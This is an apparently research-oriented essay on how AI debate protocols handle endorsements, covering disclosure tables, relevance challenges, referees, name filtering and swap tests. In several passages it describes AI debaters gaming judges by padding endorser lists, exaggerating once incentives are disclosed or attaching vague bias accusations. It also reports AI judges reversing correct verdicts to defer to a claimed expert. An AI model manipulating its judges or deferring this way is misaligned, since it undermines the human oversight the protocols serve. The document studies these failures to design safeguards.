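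The law also leaves the choice of names to the campaigns, so some lists are empty. At least five of the 14 propositions have "None submitted" on one side or both. Nobody is listed for or against Proposition 5, which would change how the state fills offices after a recall. A voter can't tell whether the measure has no opponents or its opponents didn't file the forms. A debate can avoid this by having the clerk search for endorsers and record "none found" only after the search.

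Borrowing California's criteria would leave the Civic Party out of the car-charge table. Yet party positions helped Californians choose the side closer to their own views in Boudreau and MacKenzie's experiment, and a local judge may know the party's position anyway. A debate could admit parties but use the four-year requirement to keep out groups created for the occasion. A debater could still use a relevance challenge to argue that a listed body has nothing useful to contribute.

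### Padding the list

Once a table of endorsers exists, a debater can try to win by filling it with supporters, and there is a risk that the judge will just count rows. Counting is sometimes reasonable, though. If every endorser is independent and right 70% of the time, each supporter adds 0.85 to the judge's log-odds and each opponent subtracts 0.85. Four supporters against two opponents should move an undecided judge to 84% confidence.

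But suppose two of the four supporters have copied the others. The evidence is then two against two, and the judge should stay at 50%. The two copied endorsements add no evidence, yet they move the count-based verdict by 34 points. It is easy to find two minor bodies that will sign somebody else's statement, and an AI debater could search for hundreds.

California's character limit prevents such a flood, but it makes the lists incomplete. Campaigns limited to 125 characters choose their most appealing endorsers, and disclosure was supposed to correct that selection. The limit also doesn't address connections between endorsers. The California Taxpayers Association, the Family Business Association of California and the California Hispanic Chambers of Commerce are the only listed opponents of Proposition 3, which would make a tax on high incomes permanent. The California Secretary of State's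 voter guide prints the same list. In the labels that Johnson circulated, the three are also the only listed supporters of Proposition 43, which would make local taxes harder to pass. They may have reached the same view independently on both measures, but a voter who sees them together twice has some reason to wonder whether they did.

A better remedy is to put connected endorsers in one row. The entry could read "College of Doctors; the Nurses' Guild and the Parents' Forum have adopted its statement". The judge still learns that all three support the charge, but is less tempted to count them as three. The clerk would have to decide which connections are close enough to merge, and should probably merge endorsers only when one body has plainly adopted another's position.

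Appellate courts have a similar difficulty with outside briefs. The Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) moved a warning about redundancy from the proposed rule's text to the explanatory note. The text would emphasise briefs that bring relevant matter to the court's attention. A clerk could apply that idea to the table by putting endorsers with their own evidence above those that only add a name.

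Even a well-kept table may draw attention away from the reasons. If judges respond to it, debaters will spend their turns on the doctors' reputation rather than on exhaust. Keeping the table outside the word limit doesn't prevent this, since debaters can still discuss it in their ordinary turns. Capping the words they may spend on endorsers would help, but the referee would then have to identify such discussion, which raises many of the same difficulties as a ban.

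### Old, invented and paid-for endorsements

A genuine endorsement can mislead if the endorser has since changed its mind or the proposal has changed. In advertising, the US Federal Trade Commission's 2023 *Endorsement Guides* advise advertisers to use an expert's or celebrity's endorsement only while they have good reason to believe the person still holds the view. An organisation's endorsement should come from a process that ensures it fairly reflects the organisation's collective judgement. Advertisers must also clearly disclose any connection to the endorser, such as payment, that could affect the endorsement's credibility and that the audience wouldn't expect.

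Applying the point about collective judgement would improve the car-charge table. "The College of Doctors supports the charge" could refer to a vote of the members, a decision by the board or an informal remark by the president. These deserve different weights, so the note on the exact position should record who took it.

Invented endorsements need a different safeguard. California relies partly on the threat of prosecution for perjury, which would not deter an AI debater. The clerk therefore has to find the statement on the endorser's own site, and should be suspicious of a very new site, since a debater or its operator could have created it. The endorser's founding date is useful here too, and proposed changes to the US rule on outside briefs included a requirement that any organisation less than a year old state when it was created.

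That rule also shows how hard it is to learn who is paying for a brief. *FRAP 29. Brief of an Amicus Curiae*, from the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, requires most outside filers to state their interest in the case, whether a party's lawyer wrote any of the brief, and whether a party helped pay for it. They must also name anyone else who helped pay, except their own members, so a person who joins the organisation first can fund a brief without being named.

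A proposed amendment would have closed this gap by treating people who had been members for less than a year as outsiders. According to Eid (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules*, critics feared that naming new members would discourage people from joining or groups from filing, and nobody could establish how common the evasion was. The judiciary's rules committees withdrew the package in March 2026, and in April the advisory committee voted 5 to 1, with one abstention, to drop the requirement. An earlier proposal from the advisory committee had also covered parties that provided 25% or more of a filer's revenue, but the latest text uses a narrower test of majority ownership or control.

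The committee that oversees all the federal rules approved the reduced version unanimously on 3 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Revised Amicus Disclosure Rule Advanced by Judicial Committee* (2026). It still needs further approval, so the older wording remains in force.

Unlike a court, a debate clerk can't make the Motorists' Association open its accounts, and the debaters can report only what they can find. The connections that matter most, such as funding that someone wants to hide, are so the most likely to be missing from the table. "None found" in the links column is weak evidence of independence, and the judge's instructions should include this caveat.

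Under the proposed court rule, a party must disclose its own involvement in an outside filing if it knows the filer has not. This part of the rule would transfer well to AI debate. A debater that knows the College and the Civic Party drafted their statements together should have to report it, even if neither body has mentioned it.

### When a note makes matters worse

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, gives a reason to think the notes could do harm. In the experiment, people estimated the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Each person got advice from somebody who had a better look. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. In one version, the people making the estimates learned that their adviser wanted a high number.

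Advisers exaggerated more when the people making the estimates knew about the advisers' incentive. Those people discounted the advice somewhat, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were worse than without disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may have inflated their figures to counter the discount they expected, or felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

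Guilt is a doubtful explanation for an AI debater's behavior, but training could easily produce the other response, exaggeration. If judges discount the Civic Party's support after reading that the party proposed the charge, a debater that describes the support more forcefully will win more often. A debate has two protections that the coin experiment lacked. The note on the exact position limits how far the debater can exaggerate, and the opponent can point out where the debater's description differs from the note. Whether these protections are enough is unknown.

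Notes about bias can also make people resist good arguments. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who each held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. They discussed it with ChatGPT, instructed to argue truthfully for the consensus among economists. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed.

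Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less. The share of people who abandoned the misconception altogether dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. The warned participants stayed interested, writing more and arguing back more than the others.

If the economists are right, the warning left people with more mistaken beliefs. It also worked on supporters of both parties, although Democrats and Republicans were told the model leaned in opposite directions, and the two warnings can't both be right about its overall slant. A debater could exploit this by attaching a vague accusation of bias to every endorser on the other side. So the clerk, not the debaters, should word the notes and stick to checkable facts such as "members would pay".

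A milder warning, which left out the politics of OpenAI's Sam Altman and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party, reduced persuasion by 23%. The difference between the two warnings' effects is small enough that the extra details may have added nothing, so notes that omit such associations wouldn't necessarily be safe. None of these conversations had an opponent or a judge, and nobody appears to have tested stake notes on AI judges in a debate.

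### What a verified mark covers

The closest precedent in AI debate is the marking of verified quotations. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about short stories that the judge could not read. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations from the story, which the software highlighted in yellow so the judge knew they were word for word. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from only one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But the single expert could also use highlighted quotations, so the ten-point difference measures the effect of adding an opponent, not the effect of highlighting.

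*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar system with language models as debaters and marked quotations as verified or unverified. A clerk could do the same with endorsements by quoting the sentence stating the College's position and marking it as found on the College's site.

Such a mark establishes that the quoted words exist, but not that they are representative. If the College wrote "We support a charge in principle and take no view on the price", a debater could quote the first four words and the mark would still be accurate. The opponent would have to supply the rest, and might overlook it. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the debater with the right answer had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence.

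Completeness is even harder to verify. A tool can in principle search all of a short story, but no document lists every endorser of a road charge. The clerk can confirm each row of the table but can't confirm that the table is complete.

A judge who can check only a few claims may also choose one that is true but irrelevant, see it confirmed and give too much credit to the debater that made it. A checker can reject a sound claim because of one wrong detail. Both errors occurred in an informal experiment with two language models as judges, and the judges were less accurate with a few checks than with none.

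The wording of the mark also matters, because the models in Kumar and Chopra's experiments readily deferred to a "verified source". A clerk would do better to write "statement found on the College's site, 12 March 2026" than "verified", because the longer phrase makes clear that the clerk confirmed only that the College made the statement and did not check the case for the charge.

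## Letting the opponent challenge an endorsement's relevance

A judge can read a complete table of endorsers and still not know which of them deserve any weight. Under a rule that allows relevance challenges, the opponent of the debater who cited an endorser has the job of working this out, because the opponent has the strongest motive to do it.

### From citation to ruling

The step has to be short, or debates would turn into arguments about organisations. It could work like this:

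1. A debater cites an endorsement and says in a few words what it is evidence of, such as harm to drivers or the wishes of residents.
2. The opponent may challenge it once, in at most 40 words, on one of a fixed list of grounds. Any fact in the challenge needs a link.
3. The debater who cited the endorsement replies in at most 40 words.
4. Somebody admits the endorsement, admits it for a narrower purpose or strikes it, and gives a one-sentence reason.

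The statement of purpose matters because debaters could otherwise change what they claim an endorsement supports after it is challenged. If the opponent objected that doctors have no special knowledge of fairness, the debater could reply that it had cited them only about asthma.

The judge may then use an admitted endorsement like any other evidence, but only for its stated purpose. For example, the College of Doctors' support could count towards the claim that the charge would reduce asthma, but not towards the claim that the charge is fair. The judge must ignore a struck endorsement.

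### Who should make the ruling

The deciding judge could make the ruling. This takes few extra resources, and the judge can consider how often they agree with the endorsing party, which partly determines how relevant that party's support is. But a judge who strikes an endorsement has already read it and must then disregard it, which even professional judges often fail to do.

A separate referee who never decides the main question can rule on an endorsement's relevance, so that the judge doesn't have to disregard one it has already seen. The debaters argue about the citation before the referee, out of the judge's sight, and the judge then receives the debate with or without the endorsement. The referee needs to know whose values the verdict should fit, because otherwise it can't rule on whether a political party's support is relevant. The referee can also be wrong, and if it is a copy of the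 judge's model, it may be swayed by doctors' endorsements as much as the judge would have been.

Courts have struggled to rule on experts for a similar reason. In *Argument from Expert Opinion as Legal Evidence*, the philosophers of argument Godden and Walton (2006) point out that judges and juries turn to experts because they lack specialist knowledge, which they would also need to question the experts. If they simply defer, the experts in effect decide the trial.

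American courts once accepted people as experts if they had succeeded in a relevant occupation. Critics said this test did not separate astrophysics from astrology. After a 1923 case about an early lie detector, many courts asked instead whether the expert's method had gained general acceptance in its field. A non-specialist can apply that test fairly easily, but it can exclude a reliable new method and admit an old one that nobody has examined carefully. A referee who treated a large membership or a famous name as proof of relevance would repeat the mistake of the occupational test. Godden and Walton propose treating the courts' criteria as questions to ask about an argument, and debaters can do the same.

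### Grounds for a challenge

Walton's critical questions are standard doubts to raise about common patterns of argument. *Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) lists his six questions for arguments from expert opinion. The last column of this table adapts them to groups that are not experts.

| Question | For an expert | For a party or interest group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise | How credible is this person as an expert? | Does the group know anything relevant that the judge doesn't? |
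| Field | Does the expertise cover this claim? | Does the group's knowledge concern the purpose for which the debater cites it? |
| Opinion | What did the expert say that implies the claim? | Does the group support this proposal, or a different version of it? |
| Trustworthiness | Is the expert personally reliable? | Would the group have taken the same position whether the proposal was good or bad? |
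| Consistency | Do other experts agree? | Do similar groups disagree? |
| Backup evidence | Does evidence support the claim? | Has the group given reasons that the debater could present instead? |

The trustworthiness question changes most. For an individual expert, it is mainly about honesty. In the adapted form, it is about whether the endorsement would be just as likely if the claim were false (a likelihood ratio of one), so it will often be the opponent's strongest ground for a challenge.

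Walton's questions about expertise and field don't suit an endorsement cited as evidence that an option fits residents' values, because the endorsing party needs no expertise for that purpose. The opponent should be able to ask whether residents have usually agreed with the party on similar questions, which would add a ground to Walton's list.

Opponents need separate questions for polls. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), which describes an AI system that writes critical questions, includes questions for appeals to popular opinion about whether a significant majority really holds the view, whether that majority has reliable evidence, and whether it could be mistaken or biased. If the debater cites a poll only to show what residents want, the question about evidence matters little, because residents don't need to study traffic to know what they want.

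*TRACE* (2026), a proposed scheme for auditing the reasoning behind AI systems' commitments, scores arguments partly by the share of applicable critical questions that have answers. A similar score would help a referee check whether a reply has dodged the challenge, but it would be a poor basis for a ruling. A debater could answer five of the six questions about the Motorists' Association convincingly but have no answer to the objection that the Association opposes every road charge, which would leave the endorsement nearly worthless despite its score of five out of six.

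### Attacking the link or naming someone else

An opponent can also answer an endorsement by citing another one, but this is a different kind of reply from challenging its relevance, and the difference matters for the rule. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, explains it with a distinction from the philosopher John Pollock. A rebutter is a reason to think that a claim is false, while an undercutter attacks the connection between the claim and the reason for it. For example, if an object looks red and you then learn that a red light is shining on it, the object may still be red, but its looking red is no longer evidence that it is.

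Suppose a debater cites the Association's opposition to a road charge. The reply "The Association opposes every road charge" is an undercutter, because it gives the judge a reason to put less weight on that opposition. The reply "The College of Doctors supports the charge" is a rebutter, or at least an attempt at one, and doesn't change the Association's influence.

Suppose a judge who is 50% confident in the charge reads that the Association opposes it and drops to 35%, when the invented figures used earlier for the Association justify a drop only to 48%. The opponent answers with the College's support, which the judge weighs correctly, ending at 56%. Weighing both endorsements correctly would have put the judge at 68%, so the Association still has too much influence. If the opponent instead gets the Association's endorsement struck, the judge stays at 50%, close to the warranted 48%, and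 can still hear about the College's support later.

Counter-endorsements therefore belong in the debaters' ordinary turns, not in the challenge, and the consistency question alone shouldn't be enough to strike an endorsement. If two medical bodies disagree about asthma, both are still relevant, and the judge needs to hear about both.

### Two challenges over the Motorists' Association

The debater arguing against the charge writes, "The Motorists' Association opposes the charge, which shows that it would do drivers more harm than good." The opponent challenges the Association's trustworthiness, writing, "The Association has opposed all six road charges the city has proposed, including the bridge toll. Its own survey later found that the toll had shortened members' journeys." The debater replies that the Association speaks for 40,000 drivers, who know what the charge would cost them.

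The referee should uphold this challenge. The debater has explained why the Association has a stake in the outcome, but not why anyone should expect it to support a good charge. If the cost to drivers is important, the debater can state it.

The challenge depends on the bridge toll because the opponent has to show that the Association also opposes charges that are good for drivers. If all six earlier charges had been bad for drivers, a careful critic would have opposed them all too.

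Suppose the Association supports the charge, and the debater in favour writes, "Even the Motorists' Association supports the charge, which suggests that drivers would gain from clearer roads." The opponent challenges the endorsement as outside the Association's field, writing, "The Association has no expertise in air pollution or public health, which are the main reasons for the charge." The debater replies that it cited the Association on clearer roads, that its members would have to pay the charge, and that the Association has opposed every earlier charge.

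This challenge should fail. The opponent is right about the Association's expertise, but the debater did not cite it as an authority on health. The Association's support is informative because of the same record that made its opposition uninformative, and in the earlier example that support had a likelihood ratio of 5. The opponent might have won by finding out that the council had promised to exempt the Association's members.

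### Does opposition correct judges?

No study has directly tested letting the opponent challenge an endorsement's relevance. The closest evidence is about whether having an opponent helps judges at all, and it comes from questions with right answers.

The evidence from human judges is fairly encouraging. Carro and colleagues divided 507 people among five conditions and arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the condition where each person read a debate alone and answered the question it was about. It did not improve among people who heard from a single adviser (51.3% before and 48.8% after). An opponent can thus help people who start out wrong, such as a judge who has given the Association too much credit.

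Debates had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. GPT-5.2's rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to hold a mistaken view before the debates. Under those instructions, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. A good challenge to a party's endorsement might have an equally unpredictable effect on an AI judge instructed to represent that party's voters.

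A challenge may work without a long exchange. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI model solved a programming or logic problem and a second copy of it criticised the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings of models, judges did 7 to 16 percentage points better with the critic than when they heard only the first model defending its answer, on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged.

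That supports limiting the opponent to one challenge. It is weaker evidence for dropping the reply, because the critic in this experiment was free to agree with the answer. An opponent in a debate gains from every successful objection, so it will sometimes make bad ones, and the reply is needed to point them out.

The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge did less of its own checking when a critic was present. In one of these pairings, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's objection as if it were testimony.

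The same researchers describe two cases in a companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* In the first, a program had to build a tree (a branching diagram) with a given total size. The critic stated the smallest possible total and gave a small example on which the program would fail. The judge worked through the example and changed its verdict. In the second, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrongly claimed that the code had a special case for zero and accepted the program.

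A challenge should therefore contain something the referee can check, such as the Association's position on the bridge toll. A bare claim that the Association is biased gives the referee nothing to look up. The referee also needs testing beforehand to see whether it looks things up. Both experiments used questions with known answers, and nobody knows how far their results carry over to value-laden questions.

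### Manipulation that nobody pointed out

In the experiment with detective stories, Liu and colleagues moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points by rewriting one side's turns. They left the other side's turns unchanged, so the opponent was still answering the original version and never objected to the manipulation. The result shows what can happen when nobody makes a targeted challenge, and therefore isn't evidence that opponents can't protect judges from manipulation.

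The figure also comes from rhetoric that the researchers selected for its effect, keeping a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI models towards the rewritten side and none away from it. The estimate is imprecise too, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points.

One result suggests that a challenge could help. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side when asked about bias had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Only 30% of those who judged a manipulated debate identified the right side, so an opponent who pointed it out could alert many people who would otherwise miss it. But participants were asked about bias after giving their verdicts, and those who had already rejected a side may have been quicker to call it biased. Settling this would require an experiment that adds the opponent's objection to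 some debates at random.

Participants chose the manipulated side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. But in Carro and colleagues' earlier experiment with AI debaters, the second speaker had the advantage. It is therefore hard to predict whether giving the citing debater the last word would help it, so a designer would have to test this with the intended judge or referee.

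### Checking does not cure deference

Allowing challenges assumes that people who look into an endorsement will trust it less if it deserves less trust. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias* that people don't always do this. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took that as confirmation.

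Half the participants also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research, which is similar to giving a judge a list of critical questions. The list didn't help them, as they answered 73% of the study's questions correctly, compared with 74% for the others. Where GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought only 39% of the guiding questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. A list of grounds is therefore not much use to a judge working alone. The study had no opponent, and an opponent would have had a reason to look for the contradicting evidence that participants missed.

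AI judges can fail even after they find the evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges that could run code or search databases to check whether another AI system had completed a task. When the researchers added one sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's, the judges reversed up to 40% of the verdicts they had got right without it. In 67% to 75% of the reversals by two Claude models, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion, and then overrode it to agree with the expert.

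A deciding judge could do the same with a relevance challenge. It could acknowledge that the College of Doctors has no special knowledge of fairness and still side with the College. A separate referee is probably safer. The doctors have expressed a view on the charge but not on whether their endorsement is relevant, so a referee ruling only on relevance has no expert verdict to defer to.

### A challenge repeats the name

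Psychologists use the term "continued influence" when people keep relying on a claim after accepting a correction of it. A ruling that the Association's opposition to the charge is irrelevant would be an unusual correction, because the Association does oppose the charge and the judge has no false belief to give up. If the judge sees the whole exchange, it also reads the Association's name in the citation, the challenge, the reply and the ruling.

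Brown and colleagues tested warnings but not corrections. In one line of the judge's instructions, they warned that any earlier review might be unreliable and told the judge to reach its own conclusion. In one model, the expert's false verdict reversed 18% of correct judgements without the warning and 5% with it. But the expert sentence also corrected 30% of the model's wrong judgements without the warning, and only 12% with it. A general warning to distrust endorsements could likewise leave some of their excess influence in place while leading the judge to discount useful evidence.

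Repeating the endorser's name may do less harm than repeating its position. In the same model, a note that named a source but asserted nothing had about as much effect as a meaningless note of the same length, while a confident assertion had a large effect. The opponent could therefore write "the group has opposed all six charges" without restating its position on this one. That result comes from judging software tasks, but a party's name alone may well mean more to a human voter.

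A separate referee prevents most of this repetition, because the judge sees an admitted endorsement only once and never sees a struck one. The experiments with mock jurors suggest that the judge shouldn't hear about failed challenges either. They also suggest that a judge who has to both rule on challenges and decide the debate will probably find a struck endorsement easier to ignore if the stated reason is that it is uninformative.

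### The opponent's limits

Carro and colleagues' debates limited each turn to 100 words, so a 40-word challenge would use up two fifths of a turn. A debater could therefore cite weak endorsements just to waste its opponent's space. Giving challenges their own word allowance solves that problem but leaves debaters little reason not to challenge everything.

AI debaters could easily produce many challenges. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) warns that questions written by language models may attack claims the speaker doesn't hold, or be so general that they would fit any argument. For example, "Could this group be mistaken?" is always fair to ask but almost never useful. Developers can at least test for the problem using *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025), which provides about 5,000 hand-labelled questions and uses them to compare 11 models.

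Who has to prove what also matters. *Enacting Social Argumentative Machines in Semantic Wikipedia* (2013) describes a system in which raising a critical question blocks the conclusion until somebody clarifies the issue. In a debate, that would reward an opponent for asking every question on the list. Walton prefers a model that separates assumptions, which the arguer must defend as soon as somebody questions them, from exceptions, which count only if the critic supplies evidence. The debater citing the Association should have to show on request that it opposes this version of the charge, while an opponent who claims that it opposes good charges too should have to produce evidence. A designer could also allow each side two challenges per debate and return one whenever the referee upholds it.

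Some good challenges may never be made, because questioning an expert can look arrogant. Walton notes that a clever arguer can exploit this by making anyone who doubts the expert seem presumptuous. An opponent would reasonably hesitate to tell a judge who admires doctors that the College's view is irrelevant, but would risk less by telling a referee who won't decide the debate.

The opponent also has to know the endorser's record. If it hadn't known about the bridge toll, the first challenge to the Motorists' Association would have been much weaker. Two debaters built from the same model will probably be missing the same facts, so the one that needs a fact may be no more likely to know it than the one that would prefer to hide it. The list of endorsers required by a disclosure rule would supply some of these facts.

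Even a good list will have little information on obscure groups, which gives debaters a reason to cite them. An opponent can attack the Motorists' Association's long record, but an unknown "Council for Healthy Streets" may have no record to attack. When a group has no traceable record, the referee should require the debater citing it to show why its support is informative, and strike the endorsement if the debater can't.

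## Judging without seeing endorsements

A debate can keep all endorsements from the judge who decides it, instead of having a referee rule on each one. There are several ways to do this, and they differ in how much the judge still learns of what the doctors or the motorists could have said.

### Three arrangements

Full removal uses a filter, normally an AI model separate from the judge. The debaters still read each other's turns in full. Once the debate is finished, the filter finds each statement about who supports or opposes an answer and replaces the name with a neutral placeholder. It uses the same placeholder wherever that name appears, including in the opponent's replies. In the car-charge debate, the judge would read "Organisation A supports the charge" where the debater had named the College of Doctors, and the rest of the turn would stay the same.

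The judge still sees the argument about exhaust and still knows that some organisation supports the charge. That support is very weak evidence, because on most questions either side can find an organisation that agrees with it. The judge no longer sees whatever made the doctors' support informative, such as their knowledge of asthma. A placeholder like "a medical body" would preserve some of that information, but in a city with only one College of Doctors it would also reveal the name.

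Split judging uses two judges. The checking judge reads the full debate, confirms that the College said what the debater claims, and estimates how much its support should count given everything else in the debate. The deciding judge reads only the filtered version and reports a probability. A program then combines this probability with the checking judge's estimate. If the deciding judge is 55% confident in the charge and the checking judge gives the College's support a likelihood ratio of 2.3, the combined probability is 74%.

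This arrangement keeps the endorsement's evidential weight without showing the deciding judge the endorser's name. But the result depends on how accurate the checking judge's estimate is. If the checking judge is a model that defers to doctors, it will set the ratio too high. If it overlooks the doctors' reliance on the traffic study, it will in effect count the study twice.

In two-stage judging, a single judge reads the filtered debate and records a verdict and a probability, then sees the endorsements and records any change, with a reason. Suppose the judge starts at 55% and moves to 80% after learning that the doctors support the charge. The judge gets all the information, but the endorsements still have excess influence if the second verdict is the one that counts. However, an auditor can now measure that influence in a single debate. If 74% was warranted, the judge has moved too far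 by about 0.34 in log-odds.

A designer could let the second verdict stand only when the judge's stated reason concerns something the endorser knows about, such as asthma. That check is weak, because AI judges often give reasons that omit the cues that influenced them. A judge that has committed to a first verdict may also be less likely to change it, even when it should.

### The swap test

Hiding endorsements discards evidence, so it makes sense to check first whether the judge misuses them. A designer can test an AI judge by running it on a debate, swapping the endorsers between the two sides, and running it again. In the swapped car-charge debate, the Motorists' Association supports the charge and the College of Doctors opposes it. The designer edits any replies that discuss the endorsers to match the swap and leaves everything else the same. The designer repeats this over many debates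 and counts how often the verdict flips.

Some verdicts flip when a judge reads the same debate twice, so the test also needs repeat runs with nothing changed. If 12 verdicts in 100 flip after the names are swapped and 4 in 100 flip on a repeat run, the names account for roughly 8 of the 12 flips.

Experiments that swap labels should count individual flips. Marioriyad and colleagues define their measure as the share of verdicts that change when labels are swapped, but the figures they report are differences in how often the judge chose the first answer. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in such a difference. If a swap moves 20 verdicts in 100 towards the expert and 15 away, the reported shift is 5 points even though 35 verdicts changed. Their experiment also swapped "male" and "female" labels, which shifted choices by no more than about six points in any model, so a change of label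 doesn't by itself produce the much larger shifts they found for education.

A flip beyond what chance explains shows that the verdict depended on who endorsed which side, but not that the judge was wrong to rely on the endorsements. Suppose the College's position is the only endorsement in the debate. With the invented figures used earlier, a well-informed judge who is otherwise undecided should be 70% confident in the charge if the College supports it and 30% confident if the College opposes it, so the verdict should flip.

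The absence of a flip can also mislead. When the College supports the charge and the Association opposes it, their combined likelihood ratio is 2.33 × 0.92, or about 2.14. After the swap, the College's opposition has a ratio of 0.43 and the Association's rare support has a ratio of 5, which again gives about 2.14. A well-informed judge would be 68% confident both times. The endorsements add 18 points in each version, but the swap test doesn't detect their effect. A third run without endorsements would reveal it.

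If a judge's verdict flips in this debate, the judge has probably made a mistake, perhaps by treating the Association's support as no more surprising than its opposition. But we can say this only because the example gives the likelihood ratios. A designer who lacks them can swap two invented organisations that the judge has no reason to rank. Any flips beyond the repeat rate are then unwarranted.

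### When the judge is a person

A human judge who reads the same debate again will remember it, notice that the doctors have changed sides, and probably try to be consistent. Instead of the swap test, researchers can randomly assign people to three groups that read the original debate, the swapped version or the version without endorsements. This measures the average shift but can't identify the people whose verdicts would have flipped. Detecting a shift from 45% to 55% takes about 390 judges in each group, using the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the shift. A shift half that size takes about four times as many.

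Researchers have run experiments of this kind on peer review, in which experts assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. In *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Huber and colleagues sent reviewers a finance paper written jointly by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. When only the laureate was named, 23% of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 48% when no author was named and 65% when only the little-known researcher was. Some of that difference may be warranted, since reviewers can't check everything in a paper and an author's record is evidence about the rest. But the reviewers could read the whole paper, so a 42-point difference is hard to justify on those grounds.

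Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin found a smaller effect under ordinary conditions in *Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (2017). They assigned each paper submitted to a computer science conference to two reviewers who could see the authors and two who couldn't. Seeing the names multiplied the odds that a reviewer would recommend a famous author's paper by 1.63. Neither trial could establish which reviewers made better decisions, because nobody knew which papers deserved acceptance. For the same reason, a trial could not establish which judges made better decisions in a debate about values.

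### What voters use when party labels disappear

Nonpartisan elections are the nearest political equivalent of full removal, because the ballot lists candidates without their parties. *Teams without Uniforms* (Schaffner, Streb and Wright, 2001) compared partisan and nonpartisan elections for city and state offices. *Candidate Choice Without Party Labels* (Kirkland and Coppock, 2017) reports that partisanship was no longer a statistically significant predictor of the vote in most of the nonpartisan contests. *Informing Consent* (Elmendorf and Schleicher, 2013) reports that turnout fell in most of the cases in the 2001 study and that incumbency had a larger effect in all of them. Voters who couldn't see a candidate's party seem to have relied more on whether they recognized the name.

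The places that choose nonpartisan elections may differ in other ways, so Kirkland and Coppock ran an experiment. They showed people pairs of invented candidates and randomly decided whether to include the candidates' parties. Without that information, people gave more weight to experience. Republicans turned more to candidates' careers, and Democrats to the political offices they had held. (A later note, *Errata*, corrects four numbers in the paper but none of its conclusions.)

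Experience is arguably a better reason than party to choose a mayor, but voters without party labels also use worse substitutes. Elmendorf and Schleicher cite research in which such voters gave much more weight to candidates' race, ethnicity, religion and social status. They also cite an experiment by Cindy Kam in which adding a party cue cancelled the effect of racial bias on votes about whether to keep a judge in office. *Party Labels and Vote Choice in Judicial Elections* reports that gender also had less effect on people's choices when they could see the candidates' parties. The labels also often helped people find the candidate closest to their policy views.

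The strongest recent evidence comes from North Carolina and Ohio, which changed whether their ballots showed party labels in statewide judicial races. Reece and Thompson (2026), in *Partisan Elections and Partisan Voting*, compared these races with other statewide races that always had labels. When two precincts differed by ten points in their vote for president or governor, they differed by about 9.5 points in judicial races with labels but only 4.2 points in judicial races without them. The share of voters who skipped the judicial race rose from 3% with labels to 23% without them.

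From these figures, Reece and Thompson estimate that about a third of voters could find their party's judicial candidate without a label, a fifth would vote only if the ballot had labels, and over two fifths voted without labels but roughly at random. The last estimate assumes that uninformed voters guess blindly. They found little sign that voters relied on incumbency or ballot order instead. This fits poorly with the 2001 study, but their test was rough.

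A debate judge usually can't skip the question, so a judge who would have relied on the doctors has to decide some other way. The judge could favour the longer or more confident turn, or the status quo, which in this example means no charge. Nobody has tested which of these happens. Elmendorf and Schleicher suggest that where party labels serve voters badly, the ballot could carry a better cue instead, such as the mayor's endorsement. In a debate, the filter could replace the College's name with a short, checked summary of the asthma evidence, so that the judge has something relevant to use.

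### Guessing the missing name

Removing a name achieves little if the judge can guess it. Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, asked reviewers at three software conferences to guess who wrote the papers. Between 74% and 90% of the reviews contained no correct guess. Reviewers who considered themselves experts on a paper's topic guessed more often, but their guesses were no more likely to be right.

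Judges should find it easier to guess a hidden endorser in a debate than to guess who wrote an anonymous paper. Any of thousands of researchers could have written the paper, but a city has only a few parties and professional bodies. A debater who gains from a well-known supporter can also use a slogan to hint at who it is.

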